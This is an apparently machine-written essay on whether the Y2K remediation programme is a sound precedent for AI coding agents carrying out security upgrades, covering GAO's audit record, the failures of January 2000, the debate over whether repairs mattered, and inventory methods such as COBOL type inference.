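# The Y2K repair programme as a precedent for security upgrades by AI coding agents

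## Y2K, coding agents and the argument from precedent

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in software that recorded years with two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. In the late 1990s governments and companies searched, changed and tested very large bodies of old code to remove the fault before the fixed deadline of 1 January 2000. Engineers called this work remediation. In the United States, auditors followed it across agencies and published their findings, which left an unusually full record for a software repair on that scale.

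There is now a job of similar breadth in computer security. AI models find flaws in software faster than organisations can fix them, and coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code, can change many files at once. Some writers have used Y2K as a guide to how the work might go. The comparison is hard to make precise because it mixes claims about what happened in 2000 with claims about today's software.

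### The two-digit fault

Memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, and programmers saved some of it by leaving the "19" out of years. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* describes this as a short-term measure, because programmers expected owners to replace the machines and programs long before the century ended. Official standards then reinforced the practice. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, points to a federal standard of 1968 and a national one of 1971 that both let computers exchange dates with two-digit years. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about two-digit years in 1971, but few people listened until the deadline was a few years off.

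The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, illustrated the fault with a pensioner born in 1925. In 2000 that person turns 75. A program that keeps only the last two digits does a different sum:

- four digits: 2000 − 1925 = 75
- two digits: 00 − 25 = −25

GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) explains that the computer could then treat the pensioner as not yet born, and so ineligible for benefits already being paid. Date comparisons and sorting fail for the same reason. In 1999, for example, a loan due in 2001 but recorded as due in "01" could look 98 years overdue.

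Some programs would be unaffected by the wrong number because dates mattered little to them. Others would accept it and spread errors through their databases, and still others would stop. Loeb notes that it was next to impossible to predict which would happen to a given system, so somebody had to look at every system.

### The federal programme in five phases

Individual Y2K repairs were simple, but there were a great many to make. Route Fifty's *Test of year 2000 puts administrators on the line* (1998) called the technical solution "elementary". Programmers could widen the year to four digits (field expansion), or keep two digits and have the program infer the century (windowing). The Social Security Administration alone had over 300 mission-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure would stop an agency from doing its core work. These relied on more than 35 million lines of in-house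 code and hundreds of commercial products. Much federal software was 20 to 25 years old, and Willemssen's GAO testimony to Congress, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999), described it as poorly documented and often written in obsolete languages.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide that agencies used widely, divided the work into five phases.

The first was awareness, in which an agency worked out what the fault could do to it, won the backing of its executives, appointed a programme manager and wrote a strategy. GAO included this step because most federal computing departments lacked the basic policies and tools for managing a project of this size.

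In the assessment phase, the agency drew up an inventory of its systems. For each one, staff recorded the programming language, the owner, the links to other systems, the agency work that depended on it, and whether the source code (the human-readable text of the program) still existed. They then ranked the systems by whether they had to be ready by 2000, should be ready, or could wait. GAO insisted on the ranking because agencies might not have the time or the people to convert everything.

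During renovation, the repair itself, programmers converted, replaced or retired systems. Where a repaired system exchanged data with one that still used the old date format, they wrote a "bridge", a small program that translated between the two formats. GAO wanted them to use configuration management for every change, which meant recording and controlling what changed and when.

GAO expected validation, the testing phase, to be the most demanding, taking over a year for mission-critical systems and possibly more than half of the whole budget. Agencies had to confirm that dates now worked and catch any errors the renovation had introduced. Because a test could corrupt live records, GAO advised them to build separate facilities where they could simulate the year 2000.

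In the last phase, implementation, agencies put the repaired systems back into service alongside others not yet repaired, sometimes running the old and new versions in parallel. They also prepared contingency plans. The guide assumed that formal testing finds about 80 to 90 per cent of software errors and that the rest appear in use, so it called for the final tests to be finished by autumn 1999.

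Agencies progressed at different speeds. GAO wanted renovation finished by mid-1998, but by the end of August 1997 only half of the 24 major departments and agencies had completed their assessments. The other half accounted for about 70 per cent of the estimated federal cost. Route Fifty put the total cost of repair, testing and certification at up to $6.3 billion.

### The audit record

GAO issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on Y2K. According to its retrospective, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the Defense Department's inspector general and the armed services' internal auditors issued over 200 more reports. From May 1997, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required the major agencies to report their progress every quarter. Congress held more than 100 hearings within four years.

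A House subcommittee led by Representative Stephen Horn also gave the agencies letter grades. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ready for Y2K, Lawmaker Says* reports that Horn gave many failing grades on his first report card, in July 1996, and an overall B+ on his last. The last card was the tenth, issued 40 days before the deadline. Government Executive (1999) counted 15 of the 24 agencies with an A or A-, one with a D and none with an F. The Department of Energy later told GAO that the cards had caught the attention of its senior managers.

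These documents vary in how reliable they are as evidence. The quarterly reports are the agencies' own accounts of themselves, including the rising percentages of systems they declared ready. Auditors' reports are better evidence because the auditors did not run the programmes they described. GAO's retrospective of September 2000 falls between the two, because many of the people consulted were judging work they had taken part in. Its list of lessons draws on a meeting of 22 people from government and industry and on formal submissions from nine of the 24 agencies, and GAO did not check whether those submissions were valid.

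The record is also thin on private companies. Many feared that anything they said about their readiness would get them sued, and competition law made them wary of working together. Congress passed an act in October 1998 to give them limited protection, and more information followed. Even so, the Y2K audits mostly document the experience of the US federal government.

### What a coding agent does

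A coding agent consists of a large language model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. An engineer might ask one to replace an outdated hash function (a routine that turns data into a short fingerprint) throughout a project's files.

The program sends the model the instruction and a list of available actions, such as searching the files, opening one, editing it or running a command. The model's first output might be a request to search for the function's name. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the next output might be a request to open one of the files. This loop repeats, often hundreds of times. Once the input includes the relevant code, the model outputs edits and the program writes them to disk. The model then outputs commands to build the software and run its tests. If a test fails, the program sends the error message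 to the model, which produces another round of edits.

The loop ends when the model outputs a closing message instead of another request. The result is a list of changed lines, which a person or a second agent can review before they become part of the main version of the software. On bigger jobs, one agent can divide the files among many others and combine their edits.

Two things about this procedure matter for the comparison with Y2K. First, a model works only from the text in front of it, which in a large repository means whatever the searches found. A search for a hash function's name will miss a file that selects the function only by a code number. Second, passing tests are the usual sign that the job is done, so a great deal depends on what the tests check.

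The share of this work given to AI varies. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from a Washington think tank, proposes that advanced models look for flaws while technical experts, often with the models' help, write and deploy the repairs. In Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, a tool for translating programs from one language to another, a language model does the core translation, but Intel's engineers chose not to give agents full control over the strategy. An upgrade is "AI-run" if agents do most of the searching, editing and testing, regardless of who approves it.

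### Three kinds of security upgrade

A security upgrade is a change across a body of code meant to give that code a security property. Three kinds of upgrade differ enough that a lesson from Y2K might hold for one but not another.

The most urgent security upgrade is patching many flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is a change that closes it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. It dates the surge from April, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding such flaws. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found, much as managers hired staff for Y2K repairs. *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem* (Selden, 2026)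 reports that Microsoft fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities in October and another 1,093 in November.

Selden also cites Google's count of flaws under active attack, which rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. That is a tiny number compared with the 10,477 vulnerabilities disclosed in July alone, but a defender who wants to patch only the dangerous ones has to guess which flaws will be attacked.

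Replacing cryptography is a different sort of task. Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic, and many of the digital signatures that prove where a message or program came from, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but a large enough quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand such a machine, and the US standards institute, NIST, published its first standards for it in 2024. An organisation that wants to switch has to find every place where its software uses, stores or expects the old methods, then coordinate the changes with whoever is at the other end of the connection.

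The most drastic kind of security upgrade is to rewrite code in a memory-safe language. Much of the world's software still relies on C and C++, older languages in which a mistake can let a program read or write memory outside its assigned area. Attackers exploit such mistakes to take control. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors by checking code both before and while it runs. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry cite estimates that memory errors account for around 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe code. They propose a $100 million programme that would use AI to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 by rewriting important open-source libraries (shared components that anyone may use) in Rust.

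Here the upgrade replaces the program itself, and the new version has to do everything useful that the old one did. One approach is to aim for a proof that it does. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a project, backed by the US defence research agency DARPA, that combines language models with formal methods, mathematical techniques for showing that a program behaves as specified.

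### Who has drawn the comparison

In its September 2000 retrospective, GAO had already argued that the government should apply the practices behind its Y2K success to other problems, particularly computer security and the protection of critical infrastructure. These practices included attention from top managers, complete inventories, better testing, independent reviews and contingency plans. A cybersecurity bill already before Congress that year borrowed many features of the Y2K disclosure act. GAO qualified its argument by describing Y2K as "a unique and finite challenge".

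In its comments on a draft of the same report, OMB said that commercial tools had partly automated the repairs, and that the extra productivity had removed the worry about a shortage of technicians.

The Y2K comparison came back in April 2026, as the security industry was testing the new models that find software flaws. In *Y2K 2.0*, Dash (2026) described organisations everywhere scrambling to update their systems at once, as they had before 2000. Dash wrote that this time, however, nobody knows which systems contain the equivalent of the two-digit date or when the problems will start.

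Dash, a technology writer, argues that Y2K was a real threat, contrary to popular belief, and that technical experts around the world prevented the worst of it so well that ordinary people noticed nothing. He is far less sure that such an effort could succeed again. He thinks the US government has gutted the agencies that might have led a response. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already face a flood of poor AI-written submissions and will have to pick out the real security fixes. Millions of devices will never receive an update. He finds some hope in the big technology companies' willingness to cooperate, but he doubts that keeping up with updates will be enough and expects that people will have to change how they make and share software.

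Dash compares the size and urgency of the Y2K repairs and the security upgrades. In his essay, coding agents find flaws, build attacks and generate code that wastes maintainers' time, but he does not say that AI will do the repairs. Using Y2K as a precedent for upgrades by agents therefore goes beyond his comparison.

Loeb, a historian of technology, draws a different lesson from Y2K. In his view, it showed how deeply a society had come to depend on computers that most people never saw, and how a standard adopted to save money can cause serious trouble decades later. He applies this to the spread of AI into banking, telecommunications and other infrastructure, but makes no claim about how well a repair campaign would go.

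### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets out the full argument that would take a reader from the success of Y2K remediation to confidence in AI-run security upgrades. It needs four premises:

1. The repairs kept the rollover quiet. Little went wrong in January 2000, and remediation deserves the credit. The rival view is that little would have gone wrong anyway.
2. Identifiable practices made the repairs work. Inventories, testing, independent checks and the rest of GAO's list did the job, as opposed to sheer spending or the ease of the fix.
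3. Those practices relied on features of the problem: a finite list, a known repair, a testable result, a fixed date and no adversary.
4. AI-run security upgrades share enough of those features.

If all four hold, an organisation that applies the Y2K practices to an upgrade by coding agents has good reason to expect a similar result.

The third premise is needed because a practice can succeed thanks to something in the original problem that the new one lacks. GAO's case in 2000 came close to leaving it out and arguing only that the practices had worked once and should work again. In the Y2K repairs, engineers could set a test machine's clock to the last minute of 1999 and watch what happened at midnight, which was a good test because the event they feared would come at a known time. An inventory was worth the expense because it could one day be complete, and a repaired date routine stayed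 repaired because the calendar does not change in response to a fix. Anyone who wants to apply these practices to security upgrades has to say what plays the same part there.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what counts as "enough", and the answer may differ between a month's worth of patches, a change of encryption and a rewrite in Rust. Dash fully accepts the first premise but doubts the fourth, because the list of affected systems and the date are both unknown, and the attackers have the same models as the defenders.

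## Whether the repairs explain the quiet rollover

The argument from precedent depends on the claim that so little went wrong in January 2000 because of the repairs. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), is subtitled "Crisis Averted". Sceptics answer that there was never a crisis to avert. Both sides accept that some systems failed, so a good place to start is which systems failed and whether anyone had repaired them.

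### What failed in January and February 2000

One of the worst failures began at 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, which was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the standard that many military systems follow. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) traced it to a computer at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs US spy satellites. The satellite kept working, but for two to three hours the station could not process its signals. Staff then set up a manual workaround that gave about half the normal capacity and raised that to about 90 per cent over two days, but some of the intelligence was permanently lost.

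A Y2K repair caused this failure, as the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, confirmed two weeks later in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). Engineers had tested each section of the repair separately but never the whole, because a full test would have taken the station out of service. Two of the sections turned out to be incompatible. Bacon said that other intelligence systems had covered the gap, and in CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky* the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called the consequences "insignificant". The episode is good evidence that a bad repair can do damage, but it doesn't show how the station would have fared with no repair.

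Civil aviation had trouble at the same hour. At eight US sites, including Atlanta, Denver and LaGuardia, the system that warns of sudden wind changes near the ground displayed an error and stopped. Staff restarted it, which took five minutes at one site and 2 hours 12 minutes at another. The system had no backup, and GAO noted that the outage could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. A separate weather display began sending data dated 2010, so 13 flight service stations did not get proper updates.

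Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, had a longer-lasting problem. By mid-February, 872 submitters had sent its contractors at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Officials told GAO that most of the claims traced back to hospitals, doctors and other providers that had not upgraded their systems. On 29 February, Louisiana's system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, rejected the leap day as invalid and was down for about ten hours.

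The most widespread failure GAO found affected more than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms. They used a card-processing product whose vendor said it had told them in February 1999 to upgrade. They had not, and in the first days of January 2000 their systems charged customers twice, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. By 19 January more than 5,800 of the merchants had installed the fix, and a week later two major card companies said they had corrected the vast majority of the duplicate charges.

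The card and Medicare cases are the closest the record has to a control group. The duplicate charges came from users of the card software who had not upgraded, while other users had. This is strong evidence that the fault was real and that the repair worked. The cases are also evidence that people could often correct the errors afterwards at modest cost, as the sceptics say.

### How the government counted failures

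The White House set up an Information Coordination Center for the rollover. Federal agencies, states and industry bodies reported to it twice a day from 28 December to 7 January. Each organisation marked its status green for normal, yellow for reduced service or red for significantly reduced service. An organisation that found a wrong date and corrected it before customers noticed could therefore still report green. The reports had a box for remarks on smaller problems, but the centre's director told GAO that its use was "mixed", with some organisations describing minor anomalies at length and others writing nothing.

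GAO thought it unlikely that private companies had reported every error, since the government could not require them to. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, said on 3 January that some firms were probably having glitches and not mentioning them. Information from abroad was even more limited. US embassies reported on whether the lights and telephones worked, much as any customer could, and a United Nations centre relied on what countries chose to post. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people overseas "were simply embarrassed" and kept quiet.

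The calendar also helped, because 1 January was a Saturday and agencies, banks and stock exchanges used the weekend to test systems before anyone needed them. At the Oak Ridge nuclear site, a test that weekend of the system that tracked nuclear material showed that one part was now writing four-digit years while another expected two. Staff moved the files on magnetic tape until they fixed the mismatch. One Medicare contractor changed the dates on about 11,000 bad claims itself, until the government told it to stop altering claims without the providers' agreement.

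Some reports of failures were false, including an internet report of a faulty hospital dispensing system that the Food and Drug Administration investigated. On balance, the count is still a reasonable guide to serious disruption in the United States, but not to how many systems mishandled the date.

### The sceptics' case

The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) makes the fullest case against the repairs in *The Y2K scare*. He grants that the work prevented some relatively minor problems, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K compliance was wasted. Spending was perhaps A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. He would have repaired in advance only the few mission-critical systems that had to run without a break. For the rest, he would have accepted "fix on failure", which means waiting for a system to break and then mending it.

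His main evidence comes from people who did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong in either country. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* makes the same point about Russia, China and small African nations. Quiggin adds that small businesses reopened in January with few problems, though surveys had found many of them unready.

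Officials said the rollover was quiet abroad because other countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He argues that if old mainframe code was the danger, the least advanced of the countries with many computers should have suffered most.

Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and accounting systems look ahead, so failures should have started early. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of them would fall in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000 (65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9). Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. In lifts and other equipment with built-in chips, changing a battery would often reset the clock, so a device that depended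 on the right date would have failed long before.

According to Quiggin, so many organisations spent so much because a manager who argued for waiting would get little credit if he was right and a great deal of blame, perhaps a lawsuit, if he was wrong. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because he could always attribute a quiet January to the repairs. Arthur (2000), in *The last word on Y2K*, turned the puzzle of this spending into a parable. A German town hears that the year 1000 will bring rats, and people have already spotted a few in the town hall basement. The town hires rat preventers at great expense and sees no rats, and its leaders then want to know what they paid for.

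### The reply

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) says that people had found real faults before the rollover. He led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte for several years, so he has a stake in the answer, but many of his examples come from other organisations' tests. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen, and the reactor shut down. Chrysler ran the same kind of test at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. About one in ten Visa card readers could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

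These examples vary in quality. Thomas takes several from websites that collected Y2K stories, and his list of failures after the rollover includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, for which the original source is no longer online. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported that on 1 January Koskinen described minor problems at five US nuclear plants. Thomas's most careful numbers partly support the sceptics. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Only 4 per cent of those, or about three, had a date problem. Kraft still had reason to test them, because it would have had to stop any production line whose controller it could not trust.

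Thomas describes a serious leap-year failure, which counters Quiggin's inference from the lack of publicity that past leap years had caused only trivial errors. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, could not handle the resulting zero and shut everything down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software, heard about the failure in time and switched to manual control.

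The Tasmanian plant also shows how late starters could benefit from other people's trouble. Thomas argues that this happened on a large scale. Once big customers had pressed a supplier to correct its product, every other customer could have the corrected version. Tools improved as well. In 1996 experts put the cost of repairing mainframe business code at $1 to $2 a line and expected it to pass $4 by 1998, but automation cut the cost to a few cents a line. Italy also spent money on the problem. The United Nations centre divided each country's estimated Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for computers, and got $97 for Italy and $195 for the United States.

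Quiggin had anticipated part of this reply. He asks how Italy could have borrowed the results if people had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, and why Australia did not do the same if borrowing worked. The first question applies well to lifts and factory controllers, but less well to packaged software, where one correction serves every user. The second is harder to dismiss. Not every country could wait for the others, but a small country could have waited, and Thomas's own figures suggest that doing so would have saved money.

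Thomas himself concedes that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat to sell things, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. He also accepts that systems depended on each other less tightly than people had feared, so one failure was less likely to set off the next. He falls back on the argument that some serious failures went unnoticed.

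### A silent failure in Sheffield

The clearest example comes from the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, whose laboratory estimated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Its PathLAN program, which laboratory staff had helped write 12 years earlier, calculated this risk from blood-test results, the mother's age and other details. If the risk was above a cut-off, which most centres set between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, doctors offered a more definite test that carries some risk of miscarriage.

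From January 2000 the program got the mothers' ages wrong. Its reports still looked normal, and most women should get a low-risk result anyway. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) describes one woman whose hospital told her that her Down's syndrome risk was 1 in 570 when it was 1 in 150. *Down's syndrome risks*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reports that another woman's figure was revised from 1 in 1,320 to 1 in 80.

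*An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009) reconstructs what happened next from the official inquiry. In mid-January a senior nurse at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back and telephoned the laboratory. Soon afterwards she found an older woman rated low-risk, although the service treated everyone over 35 as high-risk. A laboratory officer asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K. He said the tests had gone well, and the officer did not log the complaint.

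A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern more than once in the spring and finally put it in writing. In May someone asked the laboratory to correct two dates of birth, and when the officer typed in the new dates, the risk did not change. Within 37 minutes, one of the program's original authors found and fixed the error, which had gone uncorrected for nearly five months.

By then the laboratory had tested about 4,000 women and, by Chozos's count, told 158 of them that their risk was low when it was high. Chozos gives two births of children with Down's syndrome and two late abortions, while the Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* gives four births and two abortions. The article also quotes the inquiry's finding that past success had bred "a degree of overconfidence".

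As a single case, Sheffield cannot show how many others there were. But it exposes a weakness in fix on failure, which works only if somebody notices the failure. It is also a problem for defenders of the repair programme, because the laboratory had done its Y2K testing and used the result as a reason to ignore a correct warning.

### What the evidence supports

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims. One is that the fault was real, which has ample support, including the duplicate card charges and the Swedish reactor.

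Repairs probably prevented serious harm in large, old systems that constantly calculated with dates, such as those that pay benefits or settle bank transfers. Koskinen said that without the work, systems in telecommunications and finance "would simply have not functioned". He had run the national effort and was hardly neutral, but test results also suggest that the repairs were needed. The Pentagon's testers found many rollover faults and, according to DVIDS's *Y2K*, almost as many leap-year faults. For small firms and most devices with built-in chips, Quiggin's argument is the stronger one. No source comes close to showing that society would have broken down.

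Nobody has established that the amount spent was justified. Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not weigh costs against benefits, and Thomas himself says that the worldwide totals are poorly evidenced. The lack of evidence does not prove Quiggin's claim that most of the money was wasted, either. Some of it paid for new equipment and proper inventories of what organisations owned, which remained useful after January 2000. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin says that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there is almost no peer-reviewed research aimed at settling the question.

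The argument from precedent depends on the claim about harm, not the one about money, and the claim about harm holds for the kind of system GAO called mission-critical.

### Silence after a security upgrade

The rollover at least tested every system that used the date, within a day and whether or not its owners were ready. A security flaw does no harm until an attacker uses it, and an attacker who wants to steal data has good reason to keep the system running normally. If an organisation sees no problems after an upgrade, the upgrade may have worked, no attacker may have tried yet, or one may have succeeded unnoticed.

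To illustrate how much difference this makes, suppose an owner thinks a repair is as likely to have failed as to have worked, and then sees a month without trouble. Suppose also that a sound repair never causes trouble.

- Y2K repair: a failed one has a 90 per cent chance of showing itself within the month. After a quiet month, the chance that it failed drops from 50 per cent to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent.
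- Security upgrade: a failed one has a 20 per cent chance of meeting an attacker that month, and the owner has a 25 per cent chance of noticing. Trouble therefore shows only 5 per cent of the time, and the chance that the upgrade failed drops from 50 per cent to 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or about 49 per cent.

The real figures will vary between systems, but a low chance of attack in any one month is realistic. The flaws Google counted as under active attack in 2026 were a tiny fraction of those disclosed, so an owner who left a typical flaw unfixed would probably have seen nothing happen.

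The error in Sheffield lasted nearly five months even though no attacker was hiding it. The nurses caught it because they knew from years of experience how many high-risk results to expect, and the number was too low. Few organisations know how many break-ins they should expect to detect. Fix on failure also suits harm that can be reversed, such as a duplicate charge on a card. A company that closes a security hole still cannot retrieve customer records that someone has already copied through it.

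The quiet rollover could not show whether the repairs had introduced malicious code, because such code could have passed through midnight on 31 December without causing any failures. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, a *Communications of the ACM* column written soon after the event, warned that the rush to repair had given people a chance to plant Trojan horses (hidden malicious functions) in the code they were fixing, and that some might not come to light for some time.

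## Inventory: finding everything that must change

Y2K teams needed a list of the organisation's systems, such as the payroll program, the radar displays and the telephone exchange, and a list of the places inside each program that handled a date. The list of systems did not show an agency what to change inside them, and a team that had traced every date in one program could still miss another program that nobody had told it about.

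### Listing the systems

John Koskinen, who ran the national effort, said that before Y2K no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology. GAO repeated the remark in its retrospective, and its earlier audits of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Defense Department support it.

The FAA expected to finish its inventory by 31 May 1997. According to GAO's *FAA Computer Systems* (1998), the agency was still working on it in mid-November, when the list held 619 systems made up of about 18,000 subsystems and 65 million lines of code. By 29 December it held 741 systems. The number of mission-critical systems rose from 329 to 420 in the same six weeks, so at least a fifth of the 420 had previously been missing from the list or not marked as critical.

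This made planning difficult. The FAA's Y2K manager estimated that the whole programme would cost $246 million, but GAO thought the figure unreliable because nobody yet knew how much needed repair. By mid-November the FAA had decided what to do with only 84 of the 329 critical systems. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1997) called identifying all systems "the first, and key, step". When the FAA had largely worked out which systems needed repair, in August 1998, it had less than 17 months left to repair and test them (GAO, *FAA Systems*, 1998).

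The Defense Department had a central database of its systems, which senior officials had called "the backbone tool" for the Y2K work. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1997) describes over 9,000 entries, some of them duplicates, out of date or wrong. Each entry was supposed to contain more than 140 items of information, but managers had filled in many with the bare minimum, sometimes only a name. Among the entries for 223 systems in the department's modernisation programme, 55 per cent listed no connections to other systems and 26 per cent did not name the organisation responsible.

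The Air Force compared the central database with its own list and found over 1,100 systems that appeared only in the database. The Army found a discrepancy of more than 200 systems and decided to trust its own records. The Navy had no list of its own, so it planned to use the database anyway.

The inventory was difficult partly because staff were unsure what counted as a system until the department wrote a rule in 1997. The rule required full entries for several kinds of system, including any with an annual budget above $2 million, and a single line for each of the rest. GAO also found that the Defense Logistics Agency's Y2K inventory omitted thousands of programs written in the field.

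By March 1999, the department's assistant inspector general for auditing could put the total at about 28,000 systems, about 2,300 of them mission-critical (Lieberman, 1999, *The Year 2000 Technology Challenge at the Department of Defense*). The inventory still had gaps. His office had reported in December 1998 that the inventory of satellite-navigation receivers was incomplete, mainly because many of the organisations that had bought their own receivers did not cooperate.

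The Environmental Protection Agency could see for the first time what equipment and software each of its offices had, because it had made a list for Y2K. The housing department recorded how systems connected to one another and used that record in several later projects.

Coding agents can help less with the inventory than with changing the code. An agent can search any repository it has access to, but not a program on a field office's computer that headquarters doesn't know about. A network scan will find some forgotten machines, but somebody still has to ask around to find the rest, and some people won't answer.

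### Following a date through a program

The FAA was worried about a fault in the main computer at its centres for high-altitude traffic. The computer used the date to work out the day of the week, then used that to choose which flight plans to load. An unrepaired computer could have treated 1 January 2000, a Saturday, as 1 January 1900, a Monday, and loaded the wrong plans. Somebody had to look at the code to find a dependency like that, because a list of systems would not have revealed it.

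The obvious method was to search for words such as DATE and YEAR, but programmers had often chosen other names. COBOL, the language of much old business software, gave little help. A COBOL programmer declares each variable with a "picture" of its contents, so that `PIC 9(6)` means six decimal digits, but nothing in the declaration shows whether those digits are a date, a price or a part number. This invented fragment reminds borrowers about overdue loans:

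```
01  LOAN-REC.
    05  LOAN-NO       PIC 9(8).
    05  DUE-DATE      PIC 9(6).
01  HOLD-AREA.
    05  H-ID          PIC 9(8).
    05  H-MISC        PIC 9(6).
01  K7                PIC 9(6).
01  RUN-DAY           PIC 9(6).
01  UPDATE-COUNT      PIC 9(6).
```

    MOVE LOAN-REC TO HOLD-AREA.
    MOVE H-MISC TO K7.
    IF K7 < RUN-DAY PERFORM SEND-REMINDER.
    ADD 1 TO UPDATE-COUNT.
```

`MOVE` copies the first item into the second. `DUE-DATE` holds the year, month and day, so 15 January 2000 is 000115, and `RUN-DAY` holds today's date in the same form. A search for "DATE" finds `DUE-DATE` and, wrongly, `UPDATE-COUNT`, but misses the `IF` line, which is the line that will fail. On 31 December 1999 the program compares 000115 with 991231 and, because the due date is the smaller number, sends a reminder about a loan that is not due for another two weeks.

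A tool that follows the data does better:

1. A person marks `DUE-DATE` as a date. This starting mark is called a seed.
2. The first `MOVE` copies the whole of `LOAN-REC` into `HOLD-AREA`. Both records have an eight-digit field followed by a six-digit one, so the tool pairs the fields and marks `H-MISC` as a date.
3. The second `MOVE` copies `H-MISC` into `K7`, so `K7` is a date too.
4. The `IF` line compares `K7` with `RUN-DAY`. It makes sense to compare a date only with another date, so the tool marks `RUN-DAY`.
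5. Nothing connects `UPDATE-COUNT` to any of these, so it stays unmarked.

The tool has now found four date fields and the comparison that needs repair, despite the uninformative names `H-MISC` and `K7`.

These steps are a simple case of type inference, working out what kind of thing a variable holds from how the program uses it. *Type Inference for COBOL Systems* (van Deursen and Moonen, 1998) sets out the rules formally. The rules give each variable its own type, then merge the types of two variables whenever the program copies one to the other, compares them or uses them together in arithmetic. In `A + B < D`, for example, the addition merges the types of A and B, and the comparison merges both with the type of D.

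The rules also work between programs. When one program calls another, it passes data in a fixed order, so each item gets the same type as the variable that receives it. Van Deursen and Moonen tried this on a bank's mortgage system of 100,000 lines, in which one program passed another a plain block of 274 characters. Other statements copied the same block into a record with named fields, which let the tool work out what the block contained. Van Deursen and Moonen (2001) also found that, on average, a program in the mortgage system never used 58 per cent of the variables it declared, so the number of declared variables was a poor guide to the size of the job.

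Merging can go too far when a program reuses a variable. If the scratch variable `TMP` holds a phone number in one place and an eight-digit date in another, the rules assign phone numbers and dates to the same type. One remedy is to draw inferences in only one direction, so that copying a date into `TMP` shows that `TMP` can hold dates, but not that everything else in `TMP` is a date. Van Deursen and Moonen tested this remedy in *Understanding COBOL systems using inferred types* (1999) and found only one case of types that had grown too large. *An application of compiler technology to the year 2000 problem* (1999) describes a finer method that determines, for each appearance of a variable, whether it holds a date there.

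AnnoDomini, a commercial tool from Danish computer scientists, extended the idea to the repair itself. Eidorff, Henglein and colleagues (1999) explain in *AnnoDomini* that the user marked where years occurred in some of the data, such as file descriptions, and the tool spread the marks through the program. If two marks clashed, for example because the code copied a two-digit year into a four-digit field, the tool reported an error and suggested corrections for the user to choose from. Once the user had picked a safe format for each variable, the tool rewrote the code automatically.

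AnnoDomini's warnings were as valuable for an inventory as its marks. The tool flagged every comparison and calculation where it could not determine whether the data contained a year. In the loan program, it would have flagged the line that adds 1 to `UPDATE-COUNT`, because no seed reaches that variable, and the user would have had to check it. The user had separate lists of dates and doubtful places, and could call the inventory finished when no doubtful places remained.

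The developers' account gives no figures for how many dates the tool missed in practice. Tools of this kind also could not analyse a program whose source code had been lost. GAO told agencies in its guide to record such programs as not repairable.

### From dates to untrusted input

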